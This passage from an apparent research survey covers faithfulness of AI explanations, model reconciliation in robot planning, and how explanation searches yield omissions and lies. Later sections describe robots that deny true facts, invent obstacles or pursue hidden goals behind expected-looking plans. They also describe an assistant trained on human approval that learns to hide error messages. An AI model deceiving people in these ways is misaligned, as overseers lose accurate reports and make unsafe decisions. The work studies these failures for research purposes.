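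Ho and colleagues use "faithful" in a narrower sense than Jacovi and Goldberg. They require an answer to agree with the planner's outputs, but not to give the reason for the planner's choice. The assistant was consistent when it looked up facts or tried out new conditions, but inconsistent when asked how the planner worked or why a path took a certain shape. For example, the planner shortlists drill sites by a weighted sum of their expected scientific value and the uncertainty about that value. Depending on how the question was phrased, the assistant either gave this formula or said that the planner ranks sites by value and uses uncertainty to break ties. It tended to fail on planner features that were not explained in any document it retrieved.

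The instructions also ban technical terms such as "reward function", because scientists think in terms of ice quality and time limits. This makes the answers easier to read, but it means they leave out the quantity that the planner maximises.

### When one network writes the reasoning and moves the robot

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements, such as the next few positions of a gripper. Many recent ones first write a chain of thought, a few sentences about what is in view and what to do next. If o is the observation, z the text and a the action, the probability of a particular text and action is

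π(z, a | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o).

The second factor contains both z and o. The network receives its own text as input when it produces a movement, but it also receives the camera image, so nothing guarantees that the text affects the movement.

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) define the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" as the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of the movements it then makes. In one example, the plan is to pick up the soup, but the robot grasps the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, their network's text was reliably correct, and most failures came from the movements.

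They reduce the gap with a check while the robot is running:

1. The network writes down its next step.
2. It generates ten candidate sequences of movements, and a simulator predicts how each would end.
3. A separate model, GPT-4o, looks at the predicted final image and judges whether it fulfils the written step.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

With this check, the robot completed 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar skills, using ten candidates instead of one increased success by 15%. Changing the background and camera angle reduced the success rate to 45%, but the next-best method did much worse. All the trials were in simulation, so the robot could predict outcomes by running copies of its environment. A physical robot would have to use a less accurate substitute. The check also can't help if all ten candidates are bad.

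The check makes the text influence the robot's movements, because GPT-4o would accept different movements if the written step were different. But the text only describes what the robot will do next, not why. The network might write "pick up the soup" because of the instruction or because most of its training examples began with soup, and the check would pass either way.

Training can also make a network follow its text more closely. *From Reasoning to Action* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has the network write down the intended movement and the point the gripper should reach, then rewards actions that match. Agreement between the stated and actual state of the gripper rose from 70% to 92%, and the average position error fell from 4 millimetres to less than 2. Success rates were only two to four percentage points higher than for the same network without the reward, so most of the remaining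 failures had other causes.

### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose a driving network writes "the light is red, so I will stop" and the car stops. The text matches the action, but the network may have produced both directly from the camera image. In that case, the car would have stopped even if the text had been different.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, separate functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the network arrived at its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. The researchers compared versions of a driving network, Alpamayo, from before and after a stage of training that rewarded good driving. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' written reasoning differed and whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The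 trajectories often improved where the written reasoning had stayed the same or got worse, so the training had evidently improved the driving by some means other than better reasoning.

Their strict definition of faithfulness treats the text as a chain. The image leads to a description of the scene, the description to a justification, the justification to a manoeuvre such as "keep lane", and the manoeuvre to a trajectory. Each stage may influence the trajectory only through the next. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, even though the image supports staying in lane.

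Overwriting text on this scale is impractical during training, so Foutter and colleagues use a weaker test with five checks. The description must fit the image, the justification must fit the description, the manoeuvre must fit the justification, and the trajectory must fit both the manoeuvre and the justification. If R is 1 for a check that passes and 0 for one that fails, the score for the whole text is the product

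F = R₁ · R₂ · R₃ · R₄ · R₅,

so a single failure brings it to 0. They argue that a strictly faithful network would always score 1, but acknowledge that a network which ignores its text could do so too. In that case the text would be a rationalisation that happens to be consistent.

The first half of that argument is also open to question. A network might mistake a shadow for a pedestrian, write "pedestrian ahead" and brake for that reason. Like the search robot's report that a burning passage was clear, this text would be false but faithful to the decision. It would still fail the first check, which tests accuracy about the world.

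The researchers trained a critic named Pinocchio to make the five checks, using judgements by Gemini 3.1 Pro as training data. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. The researchers then trained a driving network with two rewards, one based on Pinocchio's verdicts and one for driving like a human expert. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 61% of this network's texts passed all five checks. A network trained with only the driving reward drove slightly more accurately, but only 43% of its texts passed. Gemini also graded this test, so any consistent errors in its judgements would have affected both the training and the result.

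In a harder test, Gemini added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. The Pinocchio-trained network's trajectory responded appropriately in 32% of the scenes, and its text in 18%. In at least nine scenes, therefore, the trajectory responded appropriately and the text did not, which suggests that the camera image can affect the steering without going through the text. Both responded appropriately in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for the newer Alpamayo 1.5. That is a difference of about five scenes to three, which the paper presents as a 1.6-fold improvement.

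### Changing the text to see what happens

A more direct test is to replace the text, keep the image the same and see whether the action changes. Like the prediction test for language models, this doesn't require understanding how the network works internally.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, replaced a driving network's reasoning with incorrect reasoning. Its score for navigation decisions fell from 72 to 12 out of 100, so its decisions depended on the text. They also trained networks to choose an action first and explain it afterwards. These performed better than networks that reasoned first, both at driving and at handling objects, but their training also differed in other ways, so the order may not account for the whole improvement.

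An explanation written after an action is post-hoc by design, because it can't have influenced the action. If Lin and colleagues are right that capable networks perform better when they explain after acting, engineers will have to choose between better performance and text that guides the robot's actions.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) corrected faulty reasoning written by two networks, which changed what one network did but had little effect on the other. Alpamayo 1.5, approaching a junction to turn left, wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight on was green, although the left-turn arrow was yellow. With corrected text, it slowed down for the stop line. DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, wrote that the arm was holding the cream cheese when it wasn't. Correcting this claim hardly changed the arm's movements.

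They saw the same contrast on a larger scale with a program that detects when a text is going wrong and steers the choice of words. In the driving network, it raised the share of correct texts from 76% to 90% and reduced collisions in difficult scenes by 30%. In the robot arm's texts, correct claims about what the gripper was holding rose from 69% to 90%, but the arm succeeded at about as many tasks as before, and the texts were no better a guide to its actions.

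*Fast ECoT* (2025) measures the same dependence by making the network act after only the first i steps of its reasoning and measuring how far the resulting action is from the one it would have taken after the full reasoning. A large difference means that the later steps mattered. When the researchers removed the reasoning entirely, the difference was notably small. They think this is because the network had originally learned to act without writing any reasoning, and the later training apparently preserved that ability.

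How much the text affects the actions therefore has to be measured for each network, and sometimes for each kind of statement. Karnik and colleagues cite an experiment in which DeepThinkVLA's movements were sensitive to the objects named in its text, but not to spatial terms or the order of the steps. Its text might be a fair guide to which object the arm will reach for but a poor guide to where the arm will put it. Even Alpamayo 1.5 doesn't always follow its text. In one of Foutter and colleagues' hazard scenes, it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down.

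Replacing the text also doesn't show why the network wrote it. A network might write "stop for the yellow arrow" whenever the car in front brakes. The text would then control the car but give the wrong reason. Testing for this requires changing the image, as Foutter and colleagues suggest for a car that changes lanes around a fallen tree. If the tree is the reason, removing it from the image should make the car stay in its lane.

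### Reconciliation without a robot model

Model reconciliation corrects one description of a task, including its preconditions and costs, to match another. A vision-language-action model contains no such description, so there is nothing to check an edit against and no definition of an optimal plan.

Ho and colleagues argue that reconciliation doesn't transfer even to their rover planner, because existing methods need discrete, labelled states and actions. That seems too pessimistic, because the planner has explicit goals, rewards and rules about speed, and a scientist can be wrong about any of them. The harder problem is testing whether a route is the best one when driving speeds are random.

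Correcting a user's beliefs to match M_R is informative because the planner actually used M_R. One could treat a learned network's written reasoning as M_R, but the network may not act on that reasoning. DeepThinkVLA's statement that it was holding the cream cheese was false, and the arm's movements hardly depended on it, so a user given that statement would learn neither the state of the world nor anything that guided the robot. The approach is more promising for a network whose actions depend on its text. A passenger who corrected Alpamayo's statement about the traffic light could change what the car did, much as the wheelchair user can correct the robot's records.

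Engineers could also build a substitute for M_R by experiment, as *Bridging the Gap* did for simulators that people can't read. They would vary the images, record how the network responds and summarise the results in statements such as "it changes lanes when something blocks the road". These statements would describe behaviour in situations like the ones tested, and would need the same label as any other reconstruction. Since there is no optimal plan, a complete explanation would have to be redefined as one that lets the user correctly predict what the network does across an agreed range of situations.

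Alternatively, a planner with an explicit model could decide on the steps and leave the movements to the network. The network trained by Zhang, Xia and colleagues can already follow text from another system. Its success rate at inserting a flower rose from 26% to 66% when GPT-5.6 Sol corrected its reasoning. If a classical planner wrote the steps, it could use ordinary model reconciliation to explain why the robot goes for the soup before the butter, and a run-time check could confirm that the arm picks up the soup. This would still not explain why the gripper closed on one side of the can rather than the other.

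## True explanations that leave false beliefs in place

When a planner with an explicit model chooses a robot's steps, the robot can limit itself to statements that are true of M_R. The listener may still keep some false beliefs, because the robot may not correct all of their mistakes. Model reconciliation leaves mistakes uncorrected by design, since the search for the smallest complete explanation (MCE) stops at the first edited model in which the plan is optimal, even if the remaining differences from M_R matter for other purposes.

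*(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, by Chakraborti and Kambhampati, describes several ways a robot could mislead someone through model reconciliation. Programmers would have to build in all of them deliberately, except for leaving things out to keep an explanation short. A robot that does this may know about a misconception and not correct it, and the human will then base later decisions on a model that is only partly true. Explicable plans are worse in this respect because they match what the human already expects, so they correct nothing.

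In one example, a supervisor asks a robot in a damaged building for a photo of the swimming pool, and the robot plans a roundabout route through the pump room. It reports rubble in two places, which rules out every better route on the supervisor's map. The supervisor later notices that a wall beside the pool has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come in that way. The robot then has to explain that this way is blocked too. A different pair of facts would have ruled out this route as well from the start. Both explanations make two changes to the supervisor's map, so the incomplete one was no shorter.

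### What the Fetch user still believes

At first, the human in the Fetch example doesn't know that the robot can move only with its arm tucked and its torso lowered, or that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The MCE includes only the arm requirement, so the human still wrongly believes that the robot can drive with its torso raised and that tucking the arm doesn't lower the torso.

These errors cancel out. A human who thinks the torso's position makes no difference to driving isn't troubled by the belief that tucking leaves the torso up. Learning the torso rule corrects the first error but not the second, so the robot's plan now seems to be missing a crouch. The explanation therefore works only as long as the human stays wrong about the torso.

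The smallest monotonic explanation (MME) doesn't have this weakness. After hearing the MME that Chakraborti and colleagues published, which consists of the torso rule and the tuck effect, the human can learn anything else about M_R without losing confidence in the plan. But the human still believes that the robot can drive with its arm out, so a plan in which it crouches instead of tucking its arm looks just as good. In M_R, that plan fails at the move, which follows from the definitions, though the 2017 paper doesn't mention it. The real Fetch may topple if someone skips the tuck, so a person who steers the robot by hand and makes it crouch instead could tip it over.

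The following comparison, also derived from the definitions, includes the second MME of the same size.

| Explanation | Errors that remain | How the human would get the robot ready to drive | Does this work in M_R? | Can another true fact make the robot's plan look wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm rule (MCE) | torso can stay up; tucking doesn't lower it | tuck | yes | yes, the torso rule |
| Torso rule and tuck effect (published MME) | arm can stay out | tuck or crouch | only the tuck | no |
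| Arm rule and tuck effect (second MME) | torso can stay up | tuck | yes | no |

So the fragile MCE leads to correct driving, while the paper's robust MME may not. The outcome depends on the starting position. If the robot began with its arm tucked and its torso up, a human who knew the arm rule but not the torso rule would drive off at once, and the move would fail.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati say in a footnote that a robot has nothing to explain once M_H lies between the MME and M_R, since the optimal decisions in those models are equivalent. Fetch is a counterexample, because the robot's plan is optimal in all of these models but the crouching plan is optimal only in the human's. Monotonicity requires only that the robot's plan stay optimal as the human learns more about M_R, so the human will keep agreeing with that plan but may still get the next decision wrong. A stricter test would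 require every plan that is optimal in the edited human model to be optimal in M_R. The published MME fails that test and the second one passes, though the test covers only one starting position and one goal.

### Beliefs the robot did not predict

All of this assumes that people change exactly the beliefs the robot mentions. In *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024) tested a similar assumption, that people who meet a contradiction change as little as they can. Sixty people read short sets of contradictory statements. In one set, worried people find it hard to concentrate, worried people have insomnia, and Alice was worried, but she had no trouble concentrating. Participants also read an explanation, from a supposedly trustworthy source, of why the contradicted rule might not hold. Vasileiou and Yeoh define the smallest revision as rejecting or altering only the claim that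 Alice was worried. In 92% of 313 usable answers, participants revised a general rule or several statements.

That percentage probably overstates the tendency, because the explanation pointed to an exception to the rule, and changing that rule alone counted as more than minimal. The number of changes is better evidence. People changed about 1.7 statements on average, even when the new fact contradicted only one rule.

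A person who hears Fetch's arm rule might likewise suppose that the robot must be compact before it drives, and conclude that the torso must be down too. That guess would be correct, but it would make the robot's plan look wrong, even if nobody told the person anything more. A robot that computes the leftover beliefs by subtracting its edits from the list of differences will miss such inferences.

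The robot's initial estimate of M_H may also be wrong. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (2020) describes Mary, who wants to explain to Bob that the floor is wet because rain came through a hole in the roof. If Mary has forgotten that Bob knows about the hole, she will mention it anyway. This breaks the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which tells speakers to say as much as the listener needs and no more. If she wrongly thinks Bob already knows that the floor is wet, she will say nothing. A better search wouldn't prevent this, because it would find no difference on this point between what Mary believes and what she thinks Bob believes.

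### Choosing among equally short explanations

Which false beliefs remain depends on which of the smallest explanations the robot gives. Sreedharan and colleagues note that several differences between the models can support the same step of a plan, and that the robot needs to mention only one of them. When several candidates are equally short and equally relevant to the plans in question, the published MCE search picks one at random.

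In *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019) asked how much importance people attach to kinds of model difference that the method treats as equal. Their brief report suggests that people prefer explanations about the effects of actions. This preference wouldn't help with Fetch, since each of the two MMEs contains one effect and one precondition. A robot that followed it could still pick the pair that leaves the human believing that the robot can drive with its arm out. Chakraborti and Kambhampati raise, but don't answer, the question of whether a robot should follow such preferences when they favor a less valid explanation.

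Caglar (2025), in *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems*, uses language models to look for the more likely edits among the many that meet the same requirement. This could exclude strange edits, but a likely edit may not be one the listener needs.

### The order and timing of facts

A robot also has to decide what to mention first. In an example from *Order Matters*, Amy suggests going to the outlet shops. Monica replies that her car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and finally that it's a holiday and the shops are closed. All three statements are true, but the first two encourage a plan that Amy has to abandon when she hears the third.

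The paper's method chooses the order of facts that minimises the total effort

ρ(M₀, M₁) + ρ(M₁, M₂) + … + ρ(Mₙ₋₁, Mₙ),

where M₀ is the human model before the explanation, each later M includes one more fact, and ρ estimates the effort of taking that fact in. A program learns ρ from the order in which people gave facts to someone trying to escape from a building. Measures of how much the listener's plan changes received large weights, which suggests that people rework their plans after every fact instead of waiting for the end.

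One of these measures is the change in the cost of the listener's best plan. In the Fetch example, suppose the robot intends to give all three facts. If it gives the arm rule, then the torso rule, then the tuck effect, the cost goes from 3 to 4 to 5 and back to 4, a total change of 3. The human agrees with the plan, then rejects it, then agrees again. If the robot gives the tuck effect first, then the arm rule and the torso rule, the cost goes from 3 to 3 to 4 to 4, a total change of 1. The order matters even more if the connection may fail. After two facts in the first order, the human thinks the plan won't work, while the first two facts in the second order already make up the safer MME.

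In a test of the method, people had to find a way out of a maze-like nuclear plant as they found out about dangerous passages one at a time. With the learned order, 26 of 27 people chose the right route, compared with 41 of 48 with a random order and 8 of 12 when the dangers came in order of distance from the start. Participants also reported less workload with the learned order. The groups were small and uneven, and the researchers used only 87 of 163 responses.

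In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) spread the facts out while the robot is working, giving each one shortly before the action it explains. A later fact may then make an earlier action look like a mistake. To prevent this, the strictest version of their method works backwards from the robot's model, M_R, and checks that no later fact can change the part of the plan the human already accepts. This is slow, so in practice they search forwards and backtrack when a conflict appears.

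A looser version explains only the next action. In five test problems about mixing drinks, the plan a planner then produced from the human model still differed from the robot's plan by 0.84 to 1, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference. Someone with a very wrong idea of the whole plan can therefore find every action reasonable as it happens.

Zakershahrak and colleagues also showed people a simulated Mars rover and asked which of its actions were questionable. Two of the 30 actions were random, so participants should have questioned them. The analysis included only the 94 participants who spotted both.

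| When participants received the facts | Actions questioned, on average |
|---|---|
| Whole MCE at the start | 7.3 |
| MCE split up at random during the task | 8.8 |
| Online explanations, three versions | 4.9 to 5.3 |

Splitting the MCE at random made the results worse, so the benefit can't come from shorter messages alone. The researchers interpret the lower numbers as a sign of greater trust. But participants only judged actions. The study didn't test whether they had learned the facts that the instructions deliberately left out, such as the rover's limited storage.

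### Questions that let the robot say less

With a contingent explanation, the robot first asks what the human believes. In the rescue example from Sreedharan and colleagues, the robot explains nothing further if the commander already knows that a path has collapsed, even though this commander doesn't know that the robot can't use its hands.

The explanation never mentions the robot's hands. If the commander next orders the robot to clear some rubble, it won't be able to. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the robot exploits the human's "(lack of) knowledge" to shorten its explanations, and say that one could see this as lying by omission. "Omission" is more accurate than "lying", since the robot denies nothing. The researchers also say that people select among reasons in much the same way.

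Asking "Are you aware that the path has collapsed?" also tells the commander that it has. A robot could use the same technique to say more, for example by asking whether the commander knows about its hands, since the answer matters to the next job. The published algorithm wouldn't do this, because it scores questions only by how short they are likely to make the exchange.

### When silence does harm

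A robot has good reasons not to tell people everything. Long explanations are hard to absorb, and Sreedharan and colleagues use the number of edits as a first approximation of that difficulty. A robot in a damaged building may also have a weak radio link and a busy commander. Chakraborti and Kambhampati's swimming-pool story ends with the robot telling the supervisor the whole truth, which takes hours.

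Defenders of selective explanations also argue that people naturally explain things this way, but the evidence is mixed. In a 2018 study, Chakraborti and colleagues asked people to explain a robot's plan themselves. Most participants listed all the differences between the two maps, and most switched to explanations like the MCE only when the researchers restricted communication. This supports leaving facts out when time or bandwidth is short, but much less so when the listener has time for the full list.

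A robot that has to leave something out can reasonably judge whether the omission does harm by asking whether the missing fact would change a decision the human will have to make. Leaving the search commander to believe that the door at P8 is locked is harmful only if someone will need the door, such as a team the commander is about to send. The same explanation can therefore be acceptable for one listener and not for another, even if both start with identical beliefs about the robot. For example, the published MME for Fetch is harmless for someone who only watches the robot but dangerous for someone who drives it.

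Caglar's work on proactive support comes close to this criterion. An agent observes a person, such as someone working in a kitchen, and estimates whether a misunderstanding is likely to make them fail. If so, it offers the smallest correction that would help. This is meant to help the person's own plan succeed, whereas model reconciliation aims to get the person to accept the robot's plan. The agent can leave an error uncorrected until it starts to matter, but this is safe only if the agent is still in contact with the person at that moment and recognises what they are trying to do.

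### Building later decisions into the search

The existing algorithms can already treat some facts as more important than others. Chakraborti and colleagues give every edit the same cost, but note that the same algorithm would work with different costs. For example, if the arm rule and the tuck effect each cost 1 and the torso rule cost 2, the published MME would cost 3 and the second MME would cost 2. The robot would then choose the second, which leaves the human able to drive it safely.

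However, costs alone can't make the robot mention the door at P8. The plan looks optimal without that fact, so an explanation that omits it always has a lower total cost, however little the fact would add. Costs can also lead the robot to leave facts out. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest raising the cost of edits the human may already know about, to avoid redundant explanations, but a designer could just as easily set costs according to what wins approval.

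To make the robot volunteer a fact that its plan doesn't need, the search would have to penalise later mistakes. One possible extension, which isn't part of the published algorithms, is to choose the complete explanation E that minimises

Σ w(e) + Σ p(d) · loss(d, M̂).

The first sum is over the edits e in E, and w(e) is the effort of conveying e. The second is over decisions d that the human may face later, each with probability p(d). M̂ is the human model after the explanation, and loss(d, M̂) is how much worse the human's choice would turn out, according to M_R, than the best choice available.

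In an invented example for the search robot, conveying each fact takes 1 unit of effort, and a commander who thinks the door is locked will send the next team on a detour that takes 10 units more than going through it. If the chance that a team will need to go that way is 30%, the usual two-fact explanation has a total of 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5. Mentioning the door as well raises the effort to 3 but removes the expected loss, so the robot should mention it. If the chance is only 5%, the total is 2.5 without the door and 3 with it, so the robot should leave it out. The two options are equal at 10%.

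The penalty has to apply to decisions rather than to individual missing facts, because errors interact. Someone who knows only Fetch's arm rule will prepare the robot correctly. If they also learn the torso rule, they will tuck the arm and then add a crouch that the robot doesn't need. Learning the second rule would make their next decision slightly worse, yet a penalty that counted uncorrected errors would fall.

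The search would also take longer, because it would have to continue past the first complete explanation until the effort of every remaining candidate was at least as high as the best total found so far. For each candidate, it would also have to predict what the human would do in each later situation, which may mean solving several more planning problems.

The hardest part is estimating p(d). A robot that can't predict what the commander will do next can't distinguish a harmless omission from a harmful one, and if its designers set every p(d) to zero, the formula goes back to finding the minimal complete explanation. One alternative is to let people ask about any difference, whether or not it affects the current plan. The wheelchair robot in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* does this, using everything in its records, including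 facts about the starting situation. This approach doesn't require predicting later decisions, but the user has to raise the subject, and a commander who is sure that the door at P8 is locked has no reason to ask about it.

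## False explanations produced by the same method

In all these cases, the robot misleads people only by omission. A few small changes to the same search would also make it produce false explanations. Chakraborti and Kambhampati make these changes step by step, removing three requirements that tie an explanation to M_R: the search must move towards M_R, the content of every edit must be true of M_R, and the plan must be optimal in M_R.

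### Removing the requirements

Changing the target of the search is enough to produce a false explanation. Suppose the search moves M_H toward an empty model, which contains no statements, instead of toward M_R. It can then only remove statements from M_H, and some of those may be true. For example, a Fetch user who knows the arm and torso rules but not the tuck effect would think the robot's plan is missing a crouch. A truthful robot would explain the tuck effect, but a search toward the empty model would remove the torso rule instead, so the robot would say that it can drive with its torso raised. The user would then accept the plan and stop believing a true safety rule.

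Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this a lie of omission, meaning that the robot denies something that is in M_R. They say it can occur only when the human's knowledge is between the MCE and the MME. The Fetch user knows more than the MCE, which is the arm rule alone, but less than an MME, so removing a true fact restores agreement.

The name "lying by omission" is confusing because people normally use it for keeping silent, but a robot that tells Chakraborti and Kambhampati's kind of lie says something false. Sreedharan and colleagues use the phrase in both senses in the same section of their book.

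If the search can move toward any model, the robot can also assert things that are not in M_R, which is a lie of commission.

Without the remaining requirement, which concerns the plan, even true edits can make a wasteful plan look optimal. For example, Fetch's plan with the pointless crouch looks optimal to someone who has heard only the arm and torso rules. Removing all three requirements leaves the persuasion process, which takes only M_H and a plan and searches for any edited model in which the plan is optimal. This is the same completeness test as in 2017, but M_R is no longer an input, so the process can't distinguish a good plan from a wasteful one, or a true edit from a false one.

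### One door or two piles of rubble

In the swimming-pool example, the supervisor can't see why the robot plans to go through the pump room. On the supervisor's map, the better routes all go through the door between the engine room and the pool. The robot could give any of the following answers, and each would make its plan optimal in the supervisor's model.

| The robot's answer | Edits | True of M_R? | Kind of explanation |
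|---|---|---|---|
| There is rubble in these two places | 2 | yes | MCE |
| There is no door there, so the map must be wrong | 1 | no | lie of omission |
| Rubble is blocking the door | 1 | no | lie of commission |
| There is a Wumpus in that area | 1 | no | lie of commission with an invented term |

A robot's false claim that the door is closed can be a lie of omission or of commission, depending on how programmers wrote the map. If the map lists open doors, the robot lies by deleting the statement that this door is open. If the map lists obstacles, it has to add a statement that the door is blocked.

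Neither model has a term for the Wumpus, a monster from an early computer game. Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest that a robot could invent such things with techniques from automated storytelling, which look up related words and opposites in a database. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest large language models as another source.

### Why a search for short explanations finds the lie

The MCE search tries each edit on its own before trying any pair. *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (Sreedharan and Bercher, 2026) describes existing methods as still mostly blind breadth-first search of this kind. With the truth constraint in place, neither pile of rubble is enough by itself, because the supervisor can still see a better route around it, so the search moves on to pairs and finds the true one. Without the constraint, "there is no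 door" is one of the single edits. It passes the test, so the search stops before it reaches the true pair.

This can happen without any preference for falsehood. Removing the constraint only adds candidates, so the shortest explanation either gets shorter or stays the same length. A false edit can put an obstacle wherever the foils meet, which in this building is the door, while a true edit can only add an obstacle where one exists. If a true and a false explanation are equally good, the published search may still return the false one, because it breaks ties at random. For the Fetch user who knows both rules, for example, explaining the tuck effect and denying the torso rule each take one edit.

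The truth constraint is also easy to detach from the rest of the method. If E⁺ is the set of statements that the robot adds and E⁻ the set that it removes, Sreedharan and Bercher write it as

E⁺ ⊆ M_R and E⁻ ∩ M_R = ∅.

One program for model reconciliation treats explanation as a contest between two planners. The leader picks the edits that make up the explanation, then carries out the robot's plan in the edited model. The follower checks whether the plan fails there or a shorter one exists. These checks can expose an incomplete explanation but not a false one. Only the leader's list of permitted edits keeps the explanation true, so if an engineer added false edits to that list, the follower's checks would work exactly as before.

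However, the lie is shorter partly because the robot has to choose from a list of small, separate facts. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, describe a similar building where several piles of rubble block the direct route and a single lie about a door would satisfy a teammate. They also give a true answer of about the same length: the left and right blocks aren't connected in the upper part of the map. A robot that could summarise like this would have less to gain from lying.

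If an explanation consists entirely of false edits, correcting all of them returns the human to the original M_H, where the plan looked wrong. Such an explanation can never be monotonic. Requiring explanations to survive further true information would therefore rule out these lies, even without an explicit rule against falsehood, but the MCE search doesn't include this requirement.

### Is lying harder to compute?

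Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that telling the truth is computationally easier. A truthful search chooses among at most

2^|M_R Δ M_H|

models, where M_R Δ M_H is the set of statements that appear in only one of the two models. For a search with no target, they give

2^(|M_R| + |M_H|).

Suppose M_R contains 20 statements and the human knows 17 of them. The truthful search covers 2³ = 8 models, while the search that allows false explanations covers 2³⁷, or about 137 billion. Lies of omission are the easiest to compute because the search can use the empty model as its target and the robot doesn't have to invent anything.

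The larger figure is only a rough guide. It is too high because it counts twice any statement that appears in both models. It also leaves out statements that appear in neither model, and the lie about the blocked door may require one of those.

*On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati, 2022) shows that listing every difference between the models always explains the plan and takes only linear time. This removes one reason for a robot to lie, since it can always find a true explanation. The hard problem is finding the shortest true explanation, and a robot is most likely to benefit from lying when it has to be brief.

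A huge space also doesn't slow a search down if there is a solution near the start. Suppose the models differ in ten places and the shortest true explanation has five edits. A search that goes strictly by length must first reject 386 models with fewer than five edits. If the vocabulary allows 60 different single edits and one of them is an effective lie, an unconstrained search will find it after testing at most 61 models. The general result about search spaces therefore offers little protection against short lies, even though it is correct.

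### Misleading someone without saying anything false

In another scene from the swimming-pool example, the robot doesn't have to explain anything because it takes the route the supervisor expects. It climbs over the rubble, hurts its feet a little and arrives at the pool. Its real goal is to relax by the water after a day of searching, but the supervisor assumes it went there to take the photo.

This is a deceptive explicable plan, because it is optimal in M_H but the goal in M_H is not the goal in M_R. The truth constraint doesn't rule this out, since there are no edits to check. Asking the robot for a minimally complete explanation (MCE) wouldn't help either, because the plan already looks optimal to the supervisor and the MCE is therefore empty. Only a method that reports differences the plan doesn't depend on, such as a full list of model differences, would reveal the robot's real goal.

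Sreedharan and colleagues also describe planners built to hide a robot's goal from an adversary. One of them accepts a plan only if at least k goals remain compatible with what the adversary can observe, so the adversary can identify the real goal with a probability of at most 1/k. Anyone who reads the program can see from this condition that its purpose is concealment. The robot at the pool can conceal its goal without such a condition, as long as it has an ordinary preference for expected behaviour and the supervisor doesn't know about the goal.

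### Does someone have to program the deception?

Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that all these forms of deception, except silence for brevity, have to be "explicitly programmed". In a companion paper, they add that the programmer doesn't need bad intentions, since a robot might mislead a teammate to help the team. Cates and Sreedharan (2026) program deception deliberately in *Mental Model-based Generation of Lies for Insider Threat Modeling*, where they generate lies to study attacks from inside an organisation.

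The claim is right about false edits in the 2017 algorithm, which can't produce one unless someone changes it. But "programmed" suggests that someone has to write the lie, when leaving out a condition is enough. Some published methods already lack part of that condition, including the 2024 logical definition by Vasileiou and colleagues and the model-free method of Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues. If someone put a false but reassuring message on the model-free method's list, the robot might well choose it.

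Whether such a robot would be lying depends on the definition. The book by Sreedharan and colleagues uses a narrow one that requires the speaker to know the statement is false. The robot doesn't meet it, because the persuasion process never uses M_R. The definition in *Truthful AI* (2021) fits better, since it counts a false statement as a lie if it was selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no effort to make it true. A false edit from an unconstrained search meets that definition if the robot benefits from a shorter message or quicker approval, even if nobody meant to deceive.

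#### Errors in the two models

A robot with a wrong M_R can accidentally say false things using the same algorithm. For instance, it might say that a door is blocked after a crew has cleared it. The robot isn't deceiving anyone, and it is honest by the definitions in *Truthful AI*, because it asserts only what it believes. The statement may still be a negligent falsehood if the robot could easily have found out that it was probably false.

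Errors in M_R do more harm when the robot also lies. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that a well-meant lie can have unexpected consequences if a sensor is faulty or information is outdated, and that people may judge the robot more harshly than if it had made an honest mistake. A lie can also keep people from correcting the original error. For example, if the robot reports both piles of rubble when one is gone, the supervisor may know this and say so, but if the robot falsely says there is no door, the supervisor has no reason to mention the rubble.

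A wrong estimate of M_H can't make a true edit false, because the truth constraint compares edits only with M_R. Dung and Son note that a true explanation may no longer convince a human who has revised their model without the robot's knowledge.

With explicable plans, however, a wrong estimate can create a false impression by accident. Suppose the supervisor radios a new goal, the message gets lost, and the expected route is the same for both goals. The robot takes that route, and the supervisor concludes that the message arrived. Chakraborti and Kambhampati acknowledge that a plan can match expectations for the wrong reasons. Whether this is deception depends on whether deception requires intent, but the supervisor's false belief is the same as if the robot had planned it.

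#### Systems trained on approval

The claim is weakest for systems that learn from people's reactions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and training makes the system produce more of what they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when those people see only part of what the system did.

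Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The user sees only the log. If it shows no error, either the assistant left the computer alone or an installation failed and the assistant hid the message. In invented numbers, a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched computer 0. A user who thinks there is a 10% chance that a clean log conceals a failure will value a clean log at −0.5. By hiding the error, the assistant raises the apparent value of its work from −5 to −0.5, although the real value is still −5. If users are this optimistic, training will teach the assistant to hide errors, even if nobody programs it to lie or thinks of the lie.

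Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a course of events s as

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)),

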